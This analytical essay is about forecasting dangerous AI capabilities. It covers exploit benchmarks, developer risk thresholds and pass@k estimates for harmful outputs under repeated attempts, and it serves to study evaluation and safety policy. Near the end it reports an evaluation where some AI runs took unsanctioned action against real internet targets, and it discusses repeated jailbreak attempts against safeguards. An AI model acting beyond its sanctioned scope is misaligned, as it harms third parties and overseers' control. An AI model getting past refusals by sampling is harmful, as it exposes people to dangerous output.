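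The two forecasts are equally accurate when measured in months. If ability rises by one unit a year, an error of half a unit is an error of six months under either scoring method. But all-or-nothing scoring gives less warning. A year before the model succeeds half the time, a tester who makes ten attempts will most likely see ten failures. With a hundred attempts, the tester would see the first success about seven months sooner.

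Scores change even faster when a task has several parts and the model must get all of them right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes SRE-Bench, a test of working out how a program functions without its source code. A challenge counts as solved only if the model meets all six objectives. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9 percent of challenges in a single attempt and Astra solved 88.0 percent. If the objectives were independent, the success rate on each one would have risen from about 91 to 98 percent, so a 7-point gain on each objective would have produced a 32-point gain in challenges solved. The objectives are probably correlated because they concern the same program, in which case the gain on each was larger than 7 points.

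### The dispute over emergent abilities

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models. In arithmetic, one of their examples, models scored close to zero until they reached a certain size, and then improved quickly.

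A year later, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, arguing that the choice of metric produced the sudden jumps. If a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently with probability p, it gets the whole answer right with probability p⁵. As p rises steadily from 50 to 70 to 90 percent, the share of correct answers rises from 3 to 17 to 59 percent. When they rescored arithmetic answers by how many symbols were wrong, the sudden jump became a gradual improvement. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image models by choosing a strict enough metric.

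This explains many of the jumps, but it doesn't make an all-or-nothing score easy to forecast. A forecaster would need to find the smooth measure before the jump and know how to convert it into a success rate. The conversion can add large errors, as it does for multiple-choice accuracy.

Evaluators also have less choice of metric when they measure harmful capabilities. A teacher can give half marks for a sum with one wrong digit, but an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) either gives an attacker control or doesn't. All-or-nothing scoring therefore accurately describes what the attacker needs.

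Partial progress can still help an attacker. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) points out that skilled people could turn an agent's unfinished exploit into a working one. A novice probably couldn't, so how much credit partial progress should get depends on who is using the model.

### Two Firefox exploits, then 181

In early 2026 Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.6 to exploit the flaws it had found in the Firefox web browser. To succeed, the model had to read and write a file on the target computer, which a web page should never be able to do. Anthropic spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts, and two succeeded. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that when Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model produced working exploits 181 times and gained partial control in 29 more attempts.

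Mythos Preview succeeded in 72.4 percent of the repeat's 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, compared with 0.8 percent for Opus 4.6. On a logistic curve, this rise requires a gain of about 1.4 units of ability if the slope is 4, but only about 0.7 if the slope is 8. We therefore can't tell from the success rates alone how much the underlying ability improved.

Counting partial successes gives some idea of how much of the jump came from the scoring. With them included, the success rates are 4.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.2 percent for Opus 4.6 and 84.0 percent for Mythos Preview. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, the odds of at least partial success rose about 30-fold, while the odds of a complete exploit rose more than 300-fold. The second figure is rough because Opus 4.6 produced only two complete exploits. Partial credit makes the jump considerably smaller, but the remaining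 increase is too large to be explained by the scoring.

In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, and that this gap was unlikely to last very long. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The prediction was correct, but it included no date or success rate, and it would have seemed about as good if the gap had taken six months to close.

Even the two exploits that Opus 4.6 completed in this experiment would have been only one step in an attack on an ordinary copy of Firefox. Anthropic had removed some of the browser's defences, including its sandbox, a barrier that limits the damage a compromised part of the browser can do. In separate work, Mythos Preview went further and combined four browser flaws into an attack that escaped the sandboxes of both the browser and the operating system.

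### A ladder of 16 capabilities

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploit development into 16 capabilities, grouped in five tiers, so that testers can see how far a failed attempt got. The test uses 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, with its sandbox switched on. An agent receives the flawed code and the patch that fixed it, and software checks which capabilities the agent demonstrates. The table gives the number of flaws on which each model reached each stage in at least one of three attempts.

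| | Reached the faulty code | Triggered the fault | Some control inside the sandbox | Access beyond the sandbox | Ran its own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
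| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column shows arbitrary code execution, the outcome an attacker wants. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) gives a higher figure for Mythos Preview, 21 flaws instead of 18. That figure combines results from the standard setup and one in which the test software sends the model reminders, for example to keep working or to finish before its budget runs out. None of the other models ran its own code in either setup, although GPT-5.5 did so on one flaw when it used OpenAI's agent software.

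Lee and Brumley published the ladder on 15 May, more than five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which was too late to give warning of the model. According to Cheng and colleagues, no public exploit benchmark at the time of the announcement was difficult enough to measure what Mythos Preview could do.

If the ladder had existed sooner, scores on its middle tier would have risen first. Cheng and colleagues found that models before Opus 4.6 could reach or trigger the flaws but made no progress towards control inside the sandbox. Anthropic was already using Opus 4.6 on Firefox in February, so a developer watching this tier would have had about two months' notice of a change.

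The size of the change would have been much harder to predict. The eight other models gained some control inside the sandbox in 54 cases and got beyond it in two. At that rate, Mythos Preview's 35 middle-tier flaws would have led to access beyond the sandbox in one or two cases, but the actual number was 21. The middle tier was also a poor guide to which model would advance. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached it on more flaws than GPT-5.5, but only GPT-5.5 got further.

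Scores on the middle tier also depended on the setup. With reminders, GPT-5.5 rose from 13 flaws to 22, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8. Technical failures also cut short more of Gemini's attempts. These changes are larger than most differences between the leading public models.

Anthropic had a private graded test before it announced Mythos Preview. The company runs each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points in open-source software and grades the worst crash by severity, from tier 1 to tier 5. Carlini and colleagues report that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 each reached tier 1 in 150 to 175 cases, tier 2 about 100 times and tier 3 only once. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes in tiers 1 and 2 and took complete control of ten targets, which is tier 5. The two earlier models had nearly the same results, so they could not establish a trend, and a single tier 3 crash from each gave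 little reason to expect ten results in tier 5.

Experts didn't foresee the change either. Lee and someone who had written an existing exploit had discussed a plan for exploiting one of the 41 flaws and dismissed it as too complex, but Mythos Preview carried it out. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber benchmarks.

#### The perfect score of GPT-6 Astra

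The ladder was in place before the next large advance. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70 percent for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI gives a model full credit for a flaw if any of five attempts ends in code execution, and otherwise gives it the share of the 16 capabilities it demonstrated. OpenAI then averages these scores over the 41 flaws, so Astra's score means that it achieved code execution at least once for every flaw.

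GPT-5.6 Sol's score is harder to interpret. A model scores 78 percent if it achieves code execution on half of the flaws and demonstrates nine capabilities on each of the others, but it also scores 78 percent if it never achieves code execution and demonstrates 12 or 13 capabilities on every flaw. Partial credit makes an average easier to extrapolate, but it can hide whether the dangerous outcome has happened, so a forecaster also needs the number of complete successes.

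The perfect score probably overstates Astra's ability, because the flaws are public and may have appeared in its training data. OpenAI found that in one task Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different known flaw and exploited that one instead. Astra also scored 100 percent at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, so the benchmark can't measure further progress.

OpenAI then built a new version from 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra scored 39.0 percent on it and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5 percent. These scores appear to count only code execution, with no partial credit. If so, they are lower than the older scores partly because the scoring is stricter and partly because the flaws are unfamiliar. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored near the maximum on the older version, so someone extrapolating from that score would have expected a modest improvement,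 not a sevenfold rise in the success rate on new flaws.

The effort needed to turn partial success into complete success varies widely. In an assessment supervised by OpenAI's experts, Astra worked for 29 hours and compromised a browser that turned out to lack some of its usual protections. Adapting the attack to the official release took another 12 hours. By contrast, GPT-5.4 exploited 15 V8 flaws in ExploitGym with the standard defences switched off, but none of those exploits worked with the defences on.

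### Easier versions of the same task

ExploitGym uses 898 known flaws from ordinary programs, the V8 JavaScript engine and the Linux kernel. An agent gets one attempt of up to two hours at each, with no partial credit. Wang and colleagues first ran the tasks with standard defences off, then turned the defences on and reran each model on the tasks it had solved.

| | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
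|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved with defences off | 15 | 54 | 120 | 157 |
| Also solved with defences on | 0 | 3 | 21 | 45 |
| Share that survived | 0% | 6% | 18% | 29% |

Every task is pass or fail, but the totals rise in moderate steps, as benchmark averages do, because the tasks differ widely in difficulty. A jump like the one in the Firefox experiment is more likely when a test's items are similar and models learn to solve them at about the same time.

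Testing without defences gives earlier warning. GPT-5.4 solved 54 tasks without defences but only three of them with defences. However, the share of exploits that still worked with defences also rose from model to model. If that share had stayed at GPT-5.4's level, about seven of GPT-5.5's 120 exploits would have worked with defences, instead of 21. A forecaster who extrapolated only from the results without defences would have underestimated progress on the harder version, for the same reason that the middle tier of ExploitBench poorly predicted the top tier.

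These totals also depend on what counts as success. To solve a task, the agent has to obtain a hidden string by exploiting the particular flaw it was given. Mythos Preview obtained the string in 226 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 210, but in many of those tasks they exploited a different flaw. An attacker wouldn't care which flaw worked. If every task where the agent obtained the string is counted, the total more than tripled from 65 for GPT-5.4 to 210 for GPT-5.5, while the official count slightly more than doubled.

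A model's score also depends on whether it keeps trying. Claude Opus 4.7 solved seven tasks, fewer than the older Opus 4.6, because it often judged a flaw impossible to exploit and stopped early. Sometimes that judgment may have been right. According to Epoch AI, the benchmark's creators estimate that only 60 to 70 percent of the flaws allow code execution, even without defences. Astra later scored 42.4 percent on an updated version, compared with 30.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If the same estimate applies to that version, Astra solved about two-thirds of the solvable tasks, and scores will level off well below 100 percent.

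Easier tasks can provide a warning only if they are actually easier for models. Irregular's FrontierCyber benchmark, which uses current software and hardware, groups its challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14 percent of the Easy group, 15 percent of Medium and 17 percent of Hard. Astra solved 63 percent of Easy, 30 percent of Medium and 39 percent of Hard. The three groups looked about equally difficult in GPT-5.6 Sol's results, so a forecaster would have seen no sign there that success on Easy challenges would come first.

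### A sharp limit on counting

The boundary between success and failure can be sharp even when testers change the difficulty in very small steps. In *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, Dai and Fan (2026) asked 205 models to count the identical items in a string, such as the same letter repeated with commas in between. They defined a model's counting capacity as the length up to which it usually gives the exact number. The median capacity was 50 items and the highest was 627.

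Claude Fable 5 counted the items in strings correctly at almost every length up to 317, then failed within a narrow range of lengths. Other models showed the same pattern. Accuracy typically fell from above 80 percent to below 20 percent over a range of lengths one-tenth of the model's capacity. A tester who had given Claude Fable 5 only strings of up to 250 items would have seen almost perfect scores and no sign of the limit.

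Dai and Fan measured how success changes with task length, and did not follow a single model through training. But because success falls within a narrow range of lengths, their result implies that success on a string of any fixed length would rise quickly over time. A model whose capacity grows by about 10 percent can go from usually miscounting a particular string to usually counting it correctly. If capacity grew by 20 percent a year, that change would take about six months.

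Requiring the exact answer accounts for some of this sharpness. Dai and Fan acknowledge that harsh metrics can create apparent jumps, so they estimated each limit from all of a model's answers instead of its first mistake. Many wrong answers were close, and some were too low by exactly 100. Giving credit for near misses would show that models keep some information about the count beyond the limit, but it would give little warning of the limit because almost all the answers before it are correct.

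A smoother measure may exist inside the models. Dai and Fan examined six open-weight models and found that, beyond their counting limit, the early layers still contained a signal that rose with the true count, but the later layers no longer converted it into the right answer. Measuring the early layers alone would have overestimated how far the models could count.

The limit also depended on details that wouldn't matter to a person. One leading model counted up to 89 letters separated by commas, but only 19 separated by section signs (§). Across 16 models and 11 versions of the task, differences between models accounted for 77 percent of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and the models ranked in much the same order across versions. A forecaster could have predicted fairly well which models would count furthest and still been wrong by a factor of almost five about where a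 particular model would fail.

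## Thresholds written in words and decided by judgment

A capability threshold is a written description, and people have to judge whether a model fits it. There is no answer key, as there is for a task like counting the letters in a string. Test scores inform the judgment but seldom settle it.

Anthropic's first policy took a more mechanical approach, using placeholder tests of autonomy made up of tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024 the company stopped relying on tests specified in advance and began requiring a positive argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Anthropic said that predefined tests could miss new risks or be stricter than the real danger warranted, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Under the current policy, staff experts draft the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible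 Scaling Officer make the final decision. The company acknowledges that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold.

### Having a capability and not ruling it out

Evaluators need positive evidence, such as a working attack, to conclude that a model has a dangerous capability, but to conclude that they can't rule it out, they only need to lack convincing evidence against it. The second conclusion can become true because the tests have stopped working, even if the danger hasn't changed.

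Suppose evaluators think there is a 20 percent chance that a new model has some dangerous ability. They give it a test that 95 percent of models with the ability and 20 percent of models without it would pass. If the model fails, the probability drops to about 1.5 percent, and most people would rule the ability out. Now suppose models have improved in other ways, so that 95 percent of those without the ability also pass. A pass then leaves the probability at 20 percent. Evaluators who require a probability below 5 percent can't rule the ability out, even though there is an 80 percent chance that the model lacks it.

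Anyone forecasting when evaluators will say "we cannot rule it out" therefore has to predict the evaluators' decisions as well as the model's capabilities. The date depends on which tests still work, what other evidence the evaluators collect and how much doubt they will accept. Predicting when a test will saturate may be easier than predicting the capability, because it is an ordinary score forecast. But evaluators can respond to saturation by writing a new test or turning to other kinds of evidence, and the forecaster would have to predict that too.

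A developer may add safeguards as a precaution long before it concludes that a model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic applied stronger biological safeguards as a precaution in May 2025. In February 2026, it described a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models passed most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the passes weren't a strong argument that the risk was high either. Longer studies hadn't resolved the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Later in 2026, at least nine months after the precaution, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. Anyone forecasting when this capability would arrive would have needed to specify which of the two dates they meant.

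### The Astra decision

In cybersecurity the same interval was less than four weeks. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level. It had concluded this the night before, based on expert assessments and what it called preliminary evaluations run over the previous few days.

OpenAI acted on the uncertainty immediately. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training and testing. Anyone forecasting when safeguards would tighten would have needed to predict 7 August.

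On 1 September OpenAI went further and concluded that Astra met the threshold. Its published case combined several kinds of evidence. Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench and its lower score on the 20 newer flaws measured skill with known flaws, but the threshold concerns unknown ones. While working on the newer set, Astra also discovered two previously unknown flaws and used them in an attack. This by-product of the test is more direct evidence about the threshold than either score.

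The expert-led assessments came closest to the written description. Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. It also found several flaws in a hardened operating system and used them to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI based its conclusion on all the evidence together, without stating how many systems would be enough to meet the threshold or what score would have kept Astra below it. A browser and an operating system are important targets, but evaluators still had to judge how far success against them would extend to other systems. Irregular's finding that Astra could not attack fully hardened targets doesn't contradict OpenAI's conclusion, because the threshold doesn't specify which targets count as hardened.

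OpenAI's own paraphrase is also looser than the formal text. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when it released the model on 3 September, describes Astra as able to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". The formal condition rules out human intervention altogether and covers flaws of every severity. The paraphrase may only be a simplification for general readers, but a forecaster with a borderline case would have needed to know which wording the evaluators had in mind.

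The ambiguity had little effect on the date, because OpenAI reached its two conclusions 25 days apart and a forecaster who confused them would have been wrong only by that much. Cyber evidence is quick to collect. An exploit either works or fails, and an expert can often find out within days, while evidence about novices in a laboratory takes months. The time between being unable to rule out a capability and confirming it seems to depend heavily on how long a decisive experiment takes, though these are only two cases.

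### Thresholds that change

Autonomy is harder to judge, partly because the definition has kept moving. The table shows how Anthropic has described its threshold for AI research.

| Date | Threshold or change |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models can significantly advance AI development |
| March 2025 | Two levels: models can fully automate entry-level research, or can dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute |
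| February 2026 | One level: models can compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| April 2026 | "Progress" means the capabilities of AI, not the productivity of researchers |
| July 2026 | A constant or slowing pace doesn't count, even if it would be far slower without AI |

A forecast made in March 2025 about when models would automate entry-level research at Anthropic had no official threshold to match it eleven months later. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic wrote that confidently ruling out this capability, the lower of its two levels, was becoming increasingly difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it replaced both levels with a single threshold. Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, point out that the new threshold matched Anthropic's earlier explanation of the higher level. The change effectively removed the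 lower level, along with a commitment to produce a detailed argument about risk once a model crossed it.

The current wording is more exact, but applying it takes some arithmetic. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, which requires 81-fold growth (9 × 9). Anthropic compares the pace both with what it would have expected and with the fastest progress it has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automation must also be a plausible cause of much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to accelerate further.

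The July revision matters if other sources of progress are slowing. Suppose growth would have fallen from ninefold a year to threefold without AI tools, and the tools kept it at ninefold. AI would then have doubled the pace of progress relative to a world without it, but the threshold would not be crossed, because the overall pace had not changed. A forecaster who correctly predicted how much AI would help could still have been wrong about the threshold. Anthropic described the threshold as "difficult to operationalize" and said it was meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement.

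Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. Under the new version, a model meets the threshold if a well-funded team could use it to do work that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so the baseline doesn't shift each time a new model appears.

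The company applied both revised thresholds in its August 2026 Risk Report. In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Mowshowitz found the new wording on AI research harder to follow but acceptable. He worried that the weapons threshold now covered only the replacement of scarce experts and excluded other routes to the same harm. The specific wording makes it easier to judge whether a model meets the definition, but a model that is dangerous in another way might not meet it.

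### A survey in place of a test

*Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's evaluations of Mythos Preview, reports that the model beat top human performance on every task in the company's automated suite for testing AI research ability. On a task that involves making code run faster, its best speed-up was 399 times, compared with 252 for Claude Opus 4.5. Yet Anthropic judged that the model couldn't replace its researchers, especially senior ones. Once a model is better than people at every task in the suite, an even higher score is little help in deciding whether it can do the rest of a researcher's job.

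The problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* reports that the model reached the top of the evaluations Anthropic had used to rule out the threshold for earlier models, and that it solved more than 80 percent of METR's software tasks, which left a very high upper limit on its time horizon. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

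METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, describes the survey in detail. The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to the software around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 percent. All 16 people would have given that answer whether they thought the chance was 45 percent or 1 percent.

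Five respondents did not choose the lowest answer at first. Anthropic contacted each of them and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the question, but the original report stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR criticised this as counting a missing answer as a negative one.

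METR was concerned that following up only the answers that implied higher risk could bias the result downwards, though it had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five. Staff could also see from the survey's title and introduction that their answers would help rule the threshold in or out, and one heading referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see". In METR's own earlier experiments, people had been poor judges of how much AI affected their work.

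METR also objected to the argument's logic, because ruling out full automation doesn't rule out a dramatic acceleration. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction of research, progress might still become dangerously fast. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but didn't think the report had shown this. On the original report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed.

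The evidence that persuaded METR came mostly from elsewhere, including its own tests and months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a key field of research. Of these, only the tests could have been available when the developer was deciding whether to release the model. Months of uneventful public use are good evidence that a model lacked a capability, but they provide little evidence about the next model, and METR's review did not cover Mythos Preview.

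### The evidence in August

By August Anthropic was less confident in its assessment than it had been in earlier reports, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer registered gains in capability, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The comment concerned Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Anthropic judged that neither the AI research threshold nor the novel weapons threshold had been met. AI had made its research significantly faster, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), but the company did not believe that it was twice as fast.

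Mowshowitz describes CoBench, one replacement for the saturated tests. It measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved. Mythos Preview scored 54.8 percent, Mythos 5 scored 50.3 and Model 2 scored 62.8. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85.

Forecasters can extrapolate towards that figure. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and its report covers models up to 15 July. A straight line through the scores of Mythos Preview and Model 2 would reach 85 percent around April 2027. But the line rests on only two points, and Mythos 5 scored below its predecessor. Anthropic had also removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which lowers that model's score and makes later gains look larger. The 85 percent figure is itself the evaluators' estimate of what replacing researchers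 would require, not a measurement of researchers, and the test only covers diagnosing problems that somebody had already chosen to work on.

Other evidence suggested a smaller advance. On Anthropic's version of the general capability index, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead, which Mowshowitz equates to about a month of progress. He suspected this was too low, because the company may have built the model for internal research rather than general use. Mythos Preview had been several months ahead of the index's trend, but Anthropic attributed that jump to human research rather than automation, so it did not count towards the threshold. So even when evaluators had measured an acceleration, they had to decide what had caused it. They also considered the views of engineers. Mowshowitz reports that a substantial number of them thought models might replace junior employees within several months.

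Elsewhere in the August report, Anthropic's judgment departed from its formal argument. It raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", while acknowledging that its own arguments probably still supported "very low". Someone who had followed those arguments would have predicted the wrong rating. The main reason for the change, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), was an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in which ten of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real targets on the internet. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber offence. Mowshowitz, who read the same report, was inclined to call the risk "medium" and noted that the categories lack strict definitions.

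### Whether sharper definitions would help

One response is that developers should write thresholds that name a test and a score, so that nobody would need to forecast a committee's decision. Mowshowitz defends a version of this view. The original idea was for developers to agree in advance what they would do if a given event occurred, and he wants them to honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing shouldn't count. Otherwise he expects them to find reasons to proceed when a release is near. He predicts that a laboratory will change a threshold if its model crosses it harmlessly, and will act on a plainly dangerous model even if it has crossed no threshold.

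Developers also have a stake in whether a threshold is declared crossed. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic admitted its old policy had created a perverse incentive. Crossing a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed it. A fixed score leaves less room for this, but the company can still revise the policy. In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one critic argued that what had always mattered was whether Anthropic's leaders thought pausing was a good idea. A defender of the revision replied that people should expect a completely new kind of risk framework to change dramatically.

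Anthropic argues that fixed tests are poor substitutes for the harm, and its record gives this some support. Its 2023 policy had a threshold for models able to replicate and adapt autonomously. A year later the company decided that this ability, at the level described, would not have justified the stronger safeguards, and it turned the threshold into a checkpoint for further testing. A strict rule would have triggered those safeguards too early. In biology, under a rule based on quick knowledge tests, models would have counted as dangerous even though laboratory evidence had not confirmed the danger. A fixed test can also miss a route to harm that nobody thought to include.

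*The current state of RSPs*, an essay on policies like Anthropic's, proposes that a well-written policy should still work if another developer adopts it and puts someone in charge who thinks concerns about advanced AI are mostly nonsense. But the essay concedes that nobody knows how to write a policy that meets this standard without being extremely conservative, because good tests for dangerous capabilities are hard to design in advance.

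A numeric threshold would be easier to forecast than a written one, but it could trigger safeguards too late. Suppose Anthropic had defined its AI research threshold as 85 percent on CoBench. Forecasting the crossing would then mean forecasting a score, which people might do to within a few months. But if models became able to replace researchers a year before they reached that score, the safeguards would be a year late even if the forecast were perfect. With a written description, evaluators can respond to the earlier danger, but outsiders find it harder to predict when they will.

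Sharper definitions are therefore useful mainly because they make developers' decisions easier to check. They would make it easier to predict when a model will officially cross a threshold, but not when it will become dangerous. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues for something more modest, that developers should at least state what evidence would change their minds, and says this should be easy. Doing so would provide some of the benefit without binding a company to one imperfect test. Anthropic's 85 percent is such a statement. OpenAI gave no equivalent figure when it announced its decision on Astra, so outsiders can't use that decision to work out how close GPT-5.6 Sol had been to the threshold.

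## Rare successes, rare failures and the average

Someone who wants to misuse a model can try many times and keep only the best result. Suppose a model has a 0.5 percent chance of completing a harmful task in one attempt. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰⁰, or about 92 percent. AISI put the cost of one cyber-range run by Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. At that price, 500 attempts would cost about $42,500, which an organised group could probably afford.

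The same task would hardly affect a benchmark average. If it were one of 500 items, and the model's chance of solving it rose from zero to 0.5 percent, the expected average would rise by 0.001 percentage points. Testers who ran the item ten times would see only failures 95 percent of the time. They would need about 600 attempts to have a 95 percent chance of at least one success.

Small errors also matter more here than in an average. If the true chance of success per attempt is 0.1 percent instead of 0.5 percent, the chance of at least one success in 500 attempts drops from 92 to 39 percent. An error of only 0.4 percentage points in the forecast for a single attempt therefore becomes an error of more than 50 points in the forecast for a persistent attacker.

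### How success grows with the number of attempts

The chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is called pass@k. If attempts at a task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

For a benchmark, pass@k is the mean of this quantity over all tasks. It depends on how success rates vary between tasks, which the single-attempt average doesn't show. The table gives three invented benchmarks on which a model averages 10 percent.

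| Success rates of the tasks | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 10% | 10% | 65% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 20% | 10% | 58% | 95% | 99.5% |
| Half 19.9%, half 0.1% | 10% | 45% | 55% | 82% |

Real models differ in the same way. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open-weight models trained to refuse them. When each model gave only its most likely answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6 percent of the requests harmfully, and Phi-4 answered 1.0 percent harmfully. After 10,000 samples per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer was 74 percent for Llama, 64 percent for Qwen and 27 percent for Phi-4. Judged by the first test alone, the three models would have looked about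 equally safe.

Researchers had found that −log(pass@k) across whole benchmarks often falls roughly as a × k^(−b), where a and b are fitted constants. This was puzzling because the chance of failing every attempt at a single task falls exponentially, which is much faster. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) showed that the slower decline comes from tasks with success rates close to zero. Models soon solve the easier tasks, so after many attempts almost all the remaining failures are on the hardest ones.

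They proved that, under mild conditions, the slower law holds only if the number of tasks with success rate p is proportional to p^(b−1) when p is near zero. A smaller b means that more of the tasks are almost impossible. When b is 1, making ten times as many attempts cuts the share of unsolved tasks to about a tenth, but when b is 0.3, it only halves that share. The pattern appeared in mathematics problems and in attempts to get around commercial models' safeguards. The exception was a version of Llama 3 whose safeguards failed on every prompt within the attempts allowed. None of the prompts was nearly impossible, and the attacks' success rate rose faster than the law predicts.

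### Estimating pass@k from fewer attempts

Measuring pass@k directly takes at least k attempts at every task, so testers who can't run that many have to extrapolate. They usually plot pass@k for small k on logarithmic scales and extend a straight line. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, found that this often predicts pass rates above 100 percent. One reason is that the points on the plot come from the same attempts, so they aren't independent. Another is that the straight-line relationship may only hold at values of k larger than the tester can measure.

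They instead estimate how success rates vary between tasks. They assume the rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between zero and one, and find the curve that best fits the observed successes and failures. They also make more attempts at tasks the model has rarely solved, because the model will almost certainly solve a task within a hundred attempts whether its success rate is a quarter or three-quarters.

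The method was tested on stored results from 10,000 attempts at each of 100 to 200 problems in programming, mathematics and harmful requests. Its predictions for up to 1,000 attempts were more accurate than those of the older methods across the models and datasets tested.

The method is less informative about tasks that no attempt has solved. Kazdan and colleagues could not measure success rates below one in 10,000. Even 10,000 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of 0.03 percent, which would give a 95 percent chance of at least one success in the next 10,000 attempts. For such tasks, the forecast depends on the assumed shape of the curve near zero, where data is scarcest.

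### Forecasting the riskiest queries

Attackers can also change what they ask, and some queries work far better than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), which came mainly from Anthropic, presents a four-step method that uses a small sample of queries to predict how risky the worst query will be in a much larger set.

1. For each test query, estimate the elicitation probability p, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be well above zero even if the model has never produced the behaviour in testing.
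2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p). Riskier queries have higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, those values follow one of three patterns, regardless of how the rest of the sample is distributed. Jones and colleagues assumed one of them, the Gumbel pattern, which produces a straight line on this scale.

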